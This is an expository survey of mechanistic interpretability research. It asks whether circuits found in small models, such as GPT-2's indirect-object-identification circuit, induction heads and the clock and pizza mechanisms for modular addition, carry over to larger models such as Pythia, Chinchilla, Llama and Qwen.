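The full circuit has 26 heads of seven kinds, some of which complicate this account. "Negative" name-movers lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps to keep the model from being too confident. Backup name-movers start copying the name only when researchers disable the regular ones, so disabling heads can change the mechanism researchers are trying to study. Wang and colleagues did not trace the MLPs, although the model fails at the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

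*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes a toy model with one layer and two heads that performs a simplified, symbolic version of the task perfectly. One head gathers information about the names and the other suppresses the wrong answers. A larger model would therefore have alternatives to GPT-2's more complex solution.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that the IOI circuit shares most of its components with the circuit for naming the colour of an object described earlier in the text. Training should favour heads that help with many predictions over heads that help only with IOI, which is also a reason to expect some of the same components in larger models.

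### The same task in Pythia

Tigges and colleagues ran the first broad test of whether circuits persist across model sizes. They searched for circuits for four tasks in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points in training. They checked the algorithm only for IOI, starting at 160 million parameters because the 70-million-parameter model never learned that task.

They first worked out the circuit in Pythia-160M, then measured how much each step depended on the expected heads. For the second step, for example, they ablated the S-inhibition heads' influence on the name-movers and divided the effect by the effect of ablating every head that could influence the name-movers. The scores were generally above 50% in all the models, and above 70% for the heads that produce the final answer. The expected steps were therefore present and important in the larger models, but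 other kinds of heads could account for much of some steps.

The algorithm stayed stable while the heads that carried it out changed. One head in Pythia-160M became a name-mover after about four billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model could still do the task. Circuits in larger models had more components, but the set of components changed less during training.

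In GPT-2 small, heads that suppress repeated words hurt performance on this task because they lower the score of the correct name, but in Pythia the same kind of head helps because it lowers the score of the wrong name. The effect of these heads therefore reversed between model families, even though the main steps stayed the same across a seventeenfold increase in size within Pythia.

### Testing for the same algorithm without describing it

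In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) offer a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm, which they call interpretive equivalence, without writing the algorithm down. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

To apply it, they alter components of a model that lie outside its circuit for the task. This produces a variant that should still use the same algorithm. They then check whether the original model's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model, where closeness means how well a linear transformation turns one set into the other. They do this for both models, repeat the procedure n times, and count the number of comparisons, s, in which a model is closer to its own variant. The score, which they call congruity, is

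congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Each repetition involves two comparisons, so s/n lies between 0 and 2. If the models use the same algorithm, each should be closer to its own variant about half the time, so s/n and the score are both about 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, s/n is 2 and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried the test on transformers that they had programmed by hand to check whether a list of ten numbers is a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Scores averaged 0.43 between pairs of programs that sorted the list, but 0.01 between a sorting program and one that looked for duplicates by counting. On IOI, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two families. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M are about the same size, so on this task a model's family matters more than its size. Sun and Toneva could not fully explain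 some exceptions, such as an unusually high score between Pythia-410M and GPT-2 small.

They argue that interpreting Pythia-160M would have been enough, since Pythia-2.8B is equivalent to it. But they could make the variants only because other researchers had already found the IOI circuit in each model. To apply the test to a new model, researchers must first find out which of its components matter, so part of the extrapolator's circle remains. They would not have to explain what those components do, which may be most of the work for a large model.

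### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

Pythia-2.8B is still a small model. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a much larger one, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, to see how it picks the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice exam. The seven-billion-parameter version scored 26% when it had to give the letter, about the same as guessing, while the 70-billion-parameter version scored 68%. There was therefore no small-model circuit to look for, and the study tested whether circuit analysis methods still work at this size.

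They largely did. Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads, but 32 heads and 13 MLPs supplied 80% of the direct positive effect on the correct letter. When the researchers replaced the outputs of these 45 components with those from a run on another question, the model mostly gave that question's answer. Tracing further back, they found "content gatherer" heads that carry information about the right answer's text to the end of the prompt. "Correct letter" heads use this information to attend to the matching letter and copy it to the output. Name-movers also attend to a token and copy it, so the two circuits end with similar components, but this does not show that they share an algorithm.

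Lieberum and colleagues had more trouble explaining what the correct letter heads respond to. They guessed that it was something like "the Nth item in a list", and found that they could compress the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without harming performance on ordinary questions. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the performance. When they used numbers instead, Chinchilla itself did badly and the heads contributed almost nothing. The heads therefore seem to respond partly to an item's place in the list and partly to the specific letters A to D. The researchers also did not explain how the model determines which answer is right, or why the two components with the largest direct effect mattered much less when indirect effects were included.

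Lieberum et al. suspect that smaller versions of Chinchilla fail at multiple-choice questions because such questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is inherently hard for a network. If so, a small model trained on many of these questions might learn to answer them, and researchers could then compare its circuit with Chinchilla's.

### Predicting a larger model's circuit

In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026), Shao, Cohen and colleagues use a smaller model to predict which components of a larger one matter for a task. They start with a list of importance scores, s, for the smaller model's heads and MLPs. They multiply it by a matrix W to get a score for each component of the larger model, and convert each score into a number m between 0 and 1. They then run the larger model with each component's activation set to

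m × (activation on the normal prompt) + (1 − m) × (activation on an altered prompt)

The altered prompt changes the information that determines the answer. Training adjusts W until the larger model's output is close to its normal output. A penalty on large values of m stops W from keeping every component.

Shao and colleagues evaluate a prediction by keeping only the top-ranked components, measuring faithfulness, and combining the results over all circuit sizes into one score. The table gives their scores for predicting circuits in the three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from those in the one-billion-parameter model. For each task, they trained W only on the other five tasks.

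| Task | Untrained W | Direct search in the larger model | Prediction from the smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Multiple choice | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Addition | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Subtraction | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Science questions, easy | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Science questions, hard | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

The predictions beat the direct search on average, but mainly because of addition and subtraction, where the direct search did no better than an untrained W. The training tasks for addition included subtraction, and vice versa. None of the other tasks was as closely related to IOI, and its prediction scored only 0.31. The predictions still depended on the smaller model's scores, since the average fell to about 0.30 when Shao and colleagues shuffled those scores among its components. But the prediction for the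 easy science questions still scored 0.40 after the shuffling, so W had learned much of what it needed for that task from the larger model itself.

The results are weaker for other pairs of models. On multiple choice, the best prediction from the one-billion to the eight-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.51 and the direct search scored 1.02, which Shao and colleagues describe as 50% recovery. The prediction scored no worse than it did for the three-billion-parameter model, but the direct search scored much better. From the 0.5-billion to the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the prediction scored 0.30 and the direct search 1.07. This counts as 28% recovery, but an untrained W would already reach 23%. If recovery is measured from the untrained score instead of zero, it is about 34% for the Llama pair and 6% for the Qwen pair.

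Llama may do better partly because Meta pruned the one-billion-parameter model from a larger one, so some components may correspond because of their common origin. The method also needs full access to the larger model, since training W means intervening on its activations thousands of times. It could reduce the computation a developer needs to search its own models, but an outsider could not use it to predict a circuit in a closed model.

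### Does the attention design matter more than size?

*Architecture, Not Scale*, by Sohan Venkatesh, counts how many attention heads must be ablated to destroy 80% of a model's performance on a task. Pythia-1.4B needed two ablations for IOI, 22 for continuing a repeated sequence and 50 for recalling facts. Qwen2.5-1.5B needed one, six and one on the same tasks. Even the seven-billion-parameter Qwen needed no more than six for any task.

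Venkatesh attributes the low counts to grouped-query attention. In Pythia every head has its own keys and values, whereas in Qwen2.5-7B the 28 heads of a layer share four sets, so disabling one set disrupts every head that uses it. This sharing could explain the low counts, but it could also make a circuit look concentrated when several heads contribute to it.

He concedes that he cannot separate the effects of the attention design from those of training. Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in their data, tokenizers and training procedures. A proper test would train matched models with and without grouped-query attention. The factual recall prompts differed too. Qwen's used a question-and-answer format, while Pythia's were plain sentences to complete.

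Another reason for caution is that in the two larger Qwen models, the most important head was in the first layer for both IOI and factual recall. Ablating it may damage processing that almost any task requires. Venkatesh's control ablations did not cause such damage, but they were in other layers, so they cannot rule this out. Grouped-query attention also doesn't seem to be enough to make circuits carry over between sizes. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 both use it, but Shao and colleagues' predictions worked much better for Llama.

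### One task, several mechanisms

All these comparisons assume that each model has one circuit for each task. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt and found that the circuits fell into distinct groups. The groups depended on whether the answer was the first or second name in the sentence in GPT-2 small, and on the wording in Pythia-160M.

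The same name-mover head in GPT-2 small takes part in both groups but receives different signals. When the answer comes second, as in "John and Mary", four earlier heads mark it as the second item of a pair, and the name-mover responds to that mark. When the answer comes first, the name-mover uses more general cues about parallel structure. On Trott's axes, the head has the same function in both cases but different relations to other components. A language model wrote these descriptions, so Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive. Such descriptions also passed their statistical check less often in the largest model they tried, Google's Gemma 2 2B (31%), than in GPT-2 small (63%) or Pythia-160M (50%).

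Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found similar variety in bigger models. They wrote several versions of each of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to the IOI sentence or replacing the names with letters. In GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they found a circuit for each version and tested it on the other versions.

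| | Both circuits worked on the other version | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI pairs | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The middle column is weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because a circuit that works on both versions when its counterpart does not may contain the counterpart's mechanism and more. The last column is stronger evidence, and it includes at least one IOI pair from each of the three models. But all nine pairs for continuing a repeated sequence worked in both directions, so mechanisms do not always vary.

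A circuit can score high on faithfulness even if it blends several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box and searched for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. The circuit they found had a faithfulness score of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. The circuit they had found for addition alone scored −0.17 on the box questions, so the single circuit was a blend of two mechanisms. Wang and colleagues drew their IOI sentences from 15 templates, so their circuit may also be a blend.

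The number of mechanisms researchers count in a model also depends on how similar two circuits must be to count as the same. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), Sun compared Gemma 2 2B's circuits for 64 kinds of addition problem, which differed in the number of digits. When a correlation of 0.4 was enough to link two circuits, all 64 formed one family. At 0.6 they formed about five families, and near 1 each circuit was its own family. Researchers who report that a circuit reappears in a larger model therefore need to give the threshold they used and the prompts they tested.

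### Which of the five claims survive?

GPT-2 small learned the IOI circuit, so a transformer can learn it. There is also good evidence that larger models contain components with the same functions. Name-movers and S-inhibition heads appear in GPT-2 and in every Pythia model that Tigges and colleagues checked for them.

The claim that larger models use the same algorithm broadly holds within the Pythia family, up to 2.8 billion parameters. It is weaker across families, because GPT-2 and Pythia share the main steps but score low on Sun and Toneva's test. It also depends on the prompts, since one model can reach the right name in more than one way. In the larger Llama and Qwen models, researchers have located important components but have not shown that these carry out GPT-2's three steps.

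There is less evidence that the known mechanism accounts for most of a larger model's performance. Tigges and colleagues' scores suggest that it accounts for a large share in Pythia, but Rai and colleagues' results show that this share could fall sharply when the sentences change. Most quantities measured in a small model also differ in larger ones. Components emerge at similar points in training across Pythia models, but their positions in the model, the size of the circuit and the number of heads needed to break it all vary.

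These results probably overstate how often circuits reappear, because Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that even small models can learn. They found that larger models performed barely better on these tasks, so replacing the small model's solution would bring little benefit. On harder tasks, the small model may have no solution to compare, just as the seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla had no working circuit for choosing the right letter.

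## Do induction heads explain in-context learning in large models?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a pattern or a new task from its prompt without any change to its parameters. In 2022, a team at Anthropic proposed that induction heads, whose workings they had traced in tiny models, might produce most in-context learning in large ones. Other researchers have since tested the proposal in larger models, and their results depend heavily on what they measure.

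### How the circuit works

Suppose that a prompt consists of the tokens A B C A B. The last time B occurred, C followed it, so C is a good guess for the next token. Two attention heads in different layers can make this guess:

1. A previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it. The vector at C now records that B came just before.
2. At the final B, an induction head searches for an earlier position that records B as the preceding token. It finds C, attends to it and raises its logit.

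The induction rule works for any tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. An ordinary transformer needs at least two layers for it, because the second head uses the output of the first, which must be in an earlier layer. Barez and colleagues note that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models, although the principle stays the same.

Researchers usually find induction heads by giving the model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. For each token in the second copy, they measure how strongly each head attends to the token that followed it in the first copy. This prefix-matching score describes a head's behaviour but doesn't identify the mechanism that produces it.

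### The original case

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers, from one-layer models without MLPs to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th:

score = L₅₀ − L₅₀₀

Here L is the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many texts. A score of 0.4 means that this probability is typically about e^0.4, or 1.5, times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th.

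In models with more than one layer, the score jumped from below 0.15 to about 0.4 within roughly the first five billion tokens of training, then stayed there. Induction heads formed during the same short period. One-layer models never formed induction heads and never learned much from context.

The two changes could have had a common cause, such as the model learning to combine layers in general. To test this, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each head could mix the preceding token's key into the current one, which otherwise requires a previous-token head. One-layer models then made the jump too, and two-layer models made it earlier in training. The researchers also ablated individual heads in the small models. In those without MLPs, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads.

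They had no ablations for their full-scale models, and they graded their evidence accordingly:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

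For large models, Olsson and colleagues argued partly from continuity. All the measurements looked alike in small and large models, so the simplest explanation was that the mechanism was the same. They also found induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that did more than copy. One helped classify phrases such as "June grape" and "blue pear" by attending mostly to earlier phrases of the same type. But they urged caution about extrapolating over many orders of magnitude, since larger models have more heads and could form other circuits during the same period.

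### Two meanings of in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues' score measures how much context helps a model predict ordinary text. In-context learning more commonly means few-shot learning, where a model works out a task from a few examples in the prompt. For instance, given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", it should answer "Cairo". Olsson and colleagues knew of both meanings and chose the first because it did not depend on which tasks they picked.

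The choice matters because ordinary text contains a lot of repetition. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) found that 31.7% of the tokens in its training text completed a pair of tokens that had already occurred in the same stretch of text. An induction head can help predict many of these, but it cannot copy "Cairo" from a prompt that does not contain the word. A circuit could therefore account for most of the improvement in loss and still contribute little to few-shot learning.

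### Function vector heads

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads that tell a model which task the examples demonstrate. For a task such as giving a word's opposite, they proceeded as follows:

1. They ran the model on many prompts with correct examples and averaged each head's output at the final token.
2. They shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task.
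3. They ran the model on the shuffled prompt, but replaced one head's output with its average from step 1.

A head's score is the resulting increase in the probability of the correct answer y:

score(head) = P(y | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − P(y | shuffled prompt)

The heads with the highest scores over many tasks are function vector heads. Adding together their average outputs for one task gives that task's function vector. Todd and colleagues added this vector to the residual stream of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on prompts that contained no examples. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, it rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the models could answer when given ten examples. The vector seems to specify the task, which later layers carry out.

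### Separating the two kinds of head

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models, and Llama 2. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both the induction score and the function vector score, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the scores were correlated. In most models, function vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and induction heads ranked similarly high on the function vector score.

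Because of this correlation, ablating every head with a high induction score also removes some heads that carry function vectors, so researchers cannot tell which removal hurt performance. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ablated the top induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function vector heads, and vice versa. They tested the models on 19 few-shot tasks, with ten examples in each prompt.

In the smallest model, induction heads and function vector heads mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as much harm as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads did much more. The gap between the two kinds of head grew with model size. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in all but the smaller models, although the difference shrank with size.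 Yin and Steinhardt conclude that their findings differ from earlier ones mainly because they used a different measure.

Yin and Steinhardt also followed the Pythia models through training. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, around the time that few-shot accuracy began to improve. Function vector heads appeared after about 16,000 steps. Many of them first had high induction scores, which fell as their function vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction helps models learn the more complex function vector mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may implement both mechanisms, but this would not explain why few-shot accuracy also depends on function vector heads with low induction scores.

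### Do models need induction heads first?

Şahin and colleagues tested the stepping-stone idea by discouraging copying during training. They trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same text, but one model's loss excluded every token that completed a repeated pair. Only one of the modified model's 128 heads ever scored above 80% on prefix matching, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. The modified model's accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was also 66% lower.

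The model trained against copying still learned from examples. On 34 tasks that call for an answer other than a copy, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one may appear in the examples by chance. When the researchers prevented this, the model trained against copying scored 22.1% and the ordinary model scored 15.1%. Function vector heads developed in both models.

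Few-shot learning therefore does not require the sudden appearance of many strong induction heads. But weaker prefix matching remained after the training and may have helped. Both models did poorly on many of the tasks, so the experiment provides little evidence about harder ones. The main comparison used one seed, although two further seeds and a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models showed similar trends.

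In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) added repeated random sequences to the training text of models with up to one billion parameters. Induction heads became more active, but few-shot performance did not consistently improve. Ablating the strongest induction heads still did more harm than ablating randomly chosen heads, and the relative harm was greatest in the models trained only on natural text. So a high induction score is a poor guide to how much a model depends on the head.

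### Evidence that induction heads still matter

The main evidence that induction heads do contribute to in-context learning in larger models comes from *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024), which studied Llama 3 8B and the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2. In one task, the model had to label letter sequences such as "X H X H" as "Foo" and random sequences as "Bar". With ten examples, Llama scored 91%. Ablating the 3% of heads with the highest induction scores lowered this to 52%, which is close to guessing. Ablating the same number of random heads from the same layers lowered it to 80%.

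Crosbie and Shutova did not spare function vector heads, so some of the damage may have come from losing those. In a second experiment, they left the heads in place and only stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens. Accuracy still fell to 59%. This is better evidence that the induction pattern itself matters, but the blocking may also have disrupted function vector heads. The blocked tokens in these prompts include the labels of earlier examples, and Todd and colleagues found that function vector heads attend mainly to the examples' answers.

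The type of task may also explain part of the disagreement. When labels such as "Foo" and "Bar" appear in the prompt, a head that copies can supply the answer. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) distinguishes heads that recognise the possible labels from heads that steer the model towards the correct one, and places induction heads in the first group. It finds that the first group's output is crucial for classification with fixed labels, while the second group's matters more for open-ended answers. Induction heads could therefore be important in large models for some few-shot tasks and not others.

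Larger models also have heads that do something like induction with more abstract material, as Olsson and colleagues had suggested. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) reports "concept" induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word, in four models with about seven or eight billion parameters. After the researchers ablated 32 ordinary induction heads in Llama 2 7B, the model paraphrased a sentence it had previously copied word for word. Concept heads also differ from function vector heads. During translation, transplanting the output of concept heads from another prompt changed which word the model translated, while transplanting the output of function vector heads changed the language it translated into. The two types overlap, though, since in each of the two Llama models one head scored highest on the measures for both.

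*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes another variant in models of similar size. When the examples show sums that are all one too high, certain heads pass on the instruction to add one. Their circuit resembles the induction circuit, but they are not the heads that Todd and colleagues' method identifies. If "induction head" covers all these variants, the 2022 proposal looks better supported than Yin and Steinhardt's results suggest, but it becomes much less specific.

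How much a model depends on induction heads varies with how it is built as well as with its size. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared three models built to a depth of 36 layers and trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One was an ordinary three-billion-parameter model, one started with four layers and grew by duplicating them, and one ran some of its layers twice. In all three, function vector heads mattered more than induction heads for few-shot learning, while induction heads mattered more for the improvement in loss, as Yin and Steinhardt had found. But the second and third models depended more on induction heads than the ordinary one. In the model that grew, ten of the 12 strongest induction heads were descended from two heads in the original four layers.

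### The same component in a different role

The evidence for claim 2, that the target contains a component with this function, is about as strong as such evidence gets for language models. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in their models of every size, except those with only one layer, and Crosbie and Shutova found heads with high prefix-matching scores in a model of 20 billion parameters. In eight small open models, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top scores between 0.87 and 0.98, compared with about 0.01 for a random head.

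Claim 3, that the algorithm is the same, is less secure. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that GPT-2 has a second way to produce the same behaviour. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the token after that copy. Both mechanisms score high on the prefix-matching test, so a high score doesn't show which one a model uses.

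Claim 4, that the mechanism accounts for most of the behaviour, does not carry over to large models for few-shot learning. At 70 million parameters, an induction head contributes about as much as a function vector head, but above one billion it contributes roughly as much as a random head. Even in small models, attention heads are only part of the explanation. *Reading Without a Reader* also ablated the MLP in the same layer as the top induction head, which reduced in-context copying at least as much as ablating the head did.

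Contrary to what claim 5 would lead us to expect, Olsson and colleagues' score settled at about 0.4 in small and large models alike. This doesn't show that the same mechanism was responsible, because different mechanisms can produce the same total, and this total mostly reflected copying. The trend that Yin and Steinhardt found is a better basis for prediction than any single model, but they measured it only up to seven billion parameters. In frontier systems, some other mechanism may in turn have taken over part of the role of function vector heads.

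## Do large language models add numbers the way toy models do?

Researchers have studied how language models add, from a one-layer toy model to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The toy model is an unusually good basis for extrapolation because researchers could write its algorithm as equations, which makes its predictions about larger models specific enough to test. Its task was modular addition, in which numbers wrap around after reaching a fixed limit, the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 5 = 3.

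### From angles to sums

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually got nearly all the others right.

The network places the numbers around several circles. On circle k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network stores this angle as its cosine and sine. To add a and b, it does the following:

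1. It converts a and b into the cosines and sines of wa and wb.
2. It combines them using the angle-addition identities:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For each possible answer c, it computes a score that reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct:
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)
4. It adds up the scores from all the circles to get the logit of c.

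The network never has to check whether the sum exceeds 113, because going past a full turn brings the angle back to the start.

The same steps work on a clock face. To add 10 and 5, take the angles 300° and 150°. Their cosines are 0.5 and −0.866, and their sines are −0.866 and 0.5. The identities give

cos = 0.5 × (−0.866) − (−0.866) × 0.5 = 0
sin = (−0.866) × (−0.866) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1

The angle with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 is 90°, which is the position of 3. In step 3, the answer 3 gets a score of 1, the answer 4 gets 0.87 and the answer 9 gets −1.

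The score for 4 is close to the score for 3, and with 113 numbers on the circle, a neighbouring answer would score 0.998 against 1 for the correct one. Using several circles solves this problem. The trained network relied on five, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the next number up about −2. These circles repeat every 8.1, 3.2, 2.8, 2.7 and 2.2 numbers, which are not meaningful intervals in everyday arithmetic.

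The evidence for this account is among the strongest in interpretability. The five cosine terms explained 95% of the variation in the network's logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the network clearly worse, while keeping only those five reduced its loss by 70%. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that a recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time, uses the same method, so it isn't unique to transformers.

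But the training was unlike a language model's. The network saw the same few thousand pairs 40,000 times and at first memorised them. It learned the general method only with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, or a similar constraint. Nanda and colleagues also caution that larger models use more and larger circuits to solve much harder tasks.

### Clock or pizza?

The method above is called the clock mechanism. A small change to the toy model can make it learn the pizza mechanism, which averages points instead of adding angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. The one with ordinary attention learned the clock, and the one with uniform attention learned the pizza.

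The clock method has to multiply the two inputs, which attention can do. The pizza method needs only sums and absolute values, which an MLP can easily compute. The midpoint of two numbers lies at half the angle of their sum (or directly opposite), so the network has to double that angle, which it can do because |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t.

Both networks got every answer right, so accuracy could not distinguish them. Their scores for an answer c on one circle, however, have different formulas:

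clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula depends on how far apart the two inputs are. On a clock face, it is 0.87 for 2 and 4 but 0 for 1 and 7, which are opposite each other.

Zhong and colleagues used two tests to distinguish clock networks from pizza networks. The first measured how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs of inputs that are the same distance apart, as a fraction of its variation over all pairs. This fraction was 0.85 for the clock network and 0.17 for the pizza network, so the pizza network's logits depended mostly on distance. The second test compared the effects of slightly changing each input's vector. A pizza network averages the two vectors, which treats both inputs alike, so the effects should match. Their similarity was 0.99 in the pizza network and 0.33 in the clock network.

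When the researchers varied the strength of attention between these two extremes, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Depth mattered even more. About 34% of the one-layer networks represented the numbers as clean circles, but only 6% to 12% of those with two, three or four layers did. The researchers defined a circle strictly and left the other solutions mostly unexplained. Even so, extrapolating from one layer to four would usually have given the wrong answer for this task.

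### Periodic patterns in language models

Circles could help a language model add numbers because the last digit in decimal notation repeats every ten numbers, even though ordinary addition does not wrap around.

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned to add numbers up to 260. They broke each layer's contribution to the logits into waves over the possible answers. The strongest fast waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. For example, a wave with period 2 separates odd answers from even ones. Slow waves, with periods as long as 520, raised the logits of all answers of roughly the right size.

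Filtering out some of the waves showed that the model needed both kinds. Without the slow waves in the MLPs' outputs, accuracy fell from 99.7% to 35.9%, and the model made errors of 10, 50 or 100 while still getting the last digit right. Without the fast waves in the attention layers' outputs, accuracy fell to 78.4%, and the errors were smaller than 6. The toy model has a counterpart to the fast waves but not the slow ones, because numbers on a circle have no overall size to estimate.

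Unlike the toy model, which learned its circles from addition alone, the language models got their waves from training on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL from scratch on only their addition problems, it developed no fast waves and its answers were often off by one. GPT-2 small scored 54% when trained this way, but 100% when it started with the number vectors from a model trained on ordinary text.

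*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces the difference to how the model splits numbers into tokens. If a number takes up several tokens, the network has to compute each token of the answer as a sum modulo 1,000. This is the toy model's task with a different modulus, and circles appear. If each number is a single token, as in GPT-2-XL, several strategies work, and the optimiser affects the representation.

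### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, made the strongest case that language models use the clock method. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B without training them further. In all three, they could approximate the vector for a number a from just nine quantities: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this shape a generalised helix, because a circle combined with a straight line forms a helix.

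The paper tests whether the models use the helix by running GPT-J on one addition problem and replacing the activation at the first number with the helix for a different number. At the layer where this had the largest effect, it raised the logit of the new correct answer by 7.2. Copying the entire activation from a problem with that different number raised it by 8.3, while using a polynomial with the same number of terms as the helix raised it by 3.1. Removing the helix did about as much damage as removing the whole activation.

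They then traced the calculation in GPT-J:

1. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position.
2. MLPs 14 to 18 produce the helix for a + b.
3. MLPs 19 to 27 convert that helix into logits.

However, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not determine how the MLPs carry out step 2, which is where the clock and pizza methods differ. They suspect that the MLPs use trigonometric identities. Their experiments are good evidence that GPT-J represents both the inputs and the sum as helices, but they don't show which method it uses to compute the sum.

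The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama than in the other two models, possibly because Llama's MLPs have a different design. The helix was less effective than a general-purpose compression of the same size for division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the clock may be one of several methods a model uses at once, and that models of other sizes may have learned different methods.

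### A collection of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had already reached a different conclusion about some of the same models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. They found that about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, 1.5% of the total, were enough for good performance, and that most of these neurons followed simple rules. For 226 − 68, for instance, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to whether the first number is even. Each neuron slightly favours the right answer, and together they usually make it the most likely one. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

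The researchers sorted 91% of the important neurons in the smaller Llama by type of rule, then disabled one type at a time. Accuracy on problems that matched the disabled type fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, while accuracy on other problems fell less. Disabling the neurons whose rules matched a particular problem also did much more harm than disabling the same number of other neurons, and this held in the 70-billion-parameter model too. The problems that the smaller Llama got wrong had slightly more matching neurons than the problems it got right, but those neurons gave the right answer less support in total.

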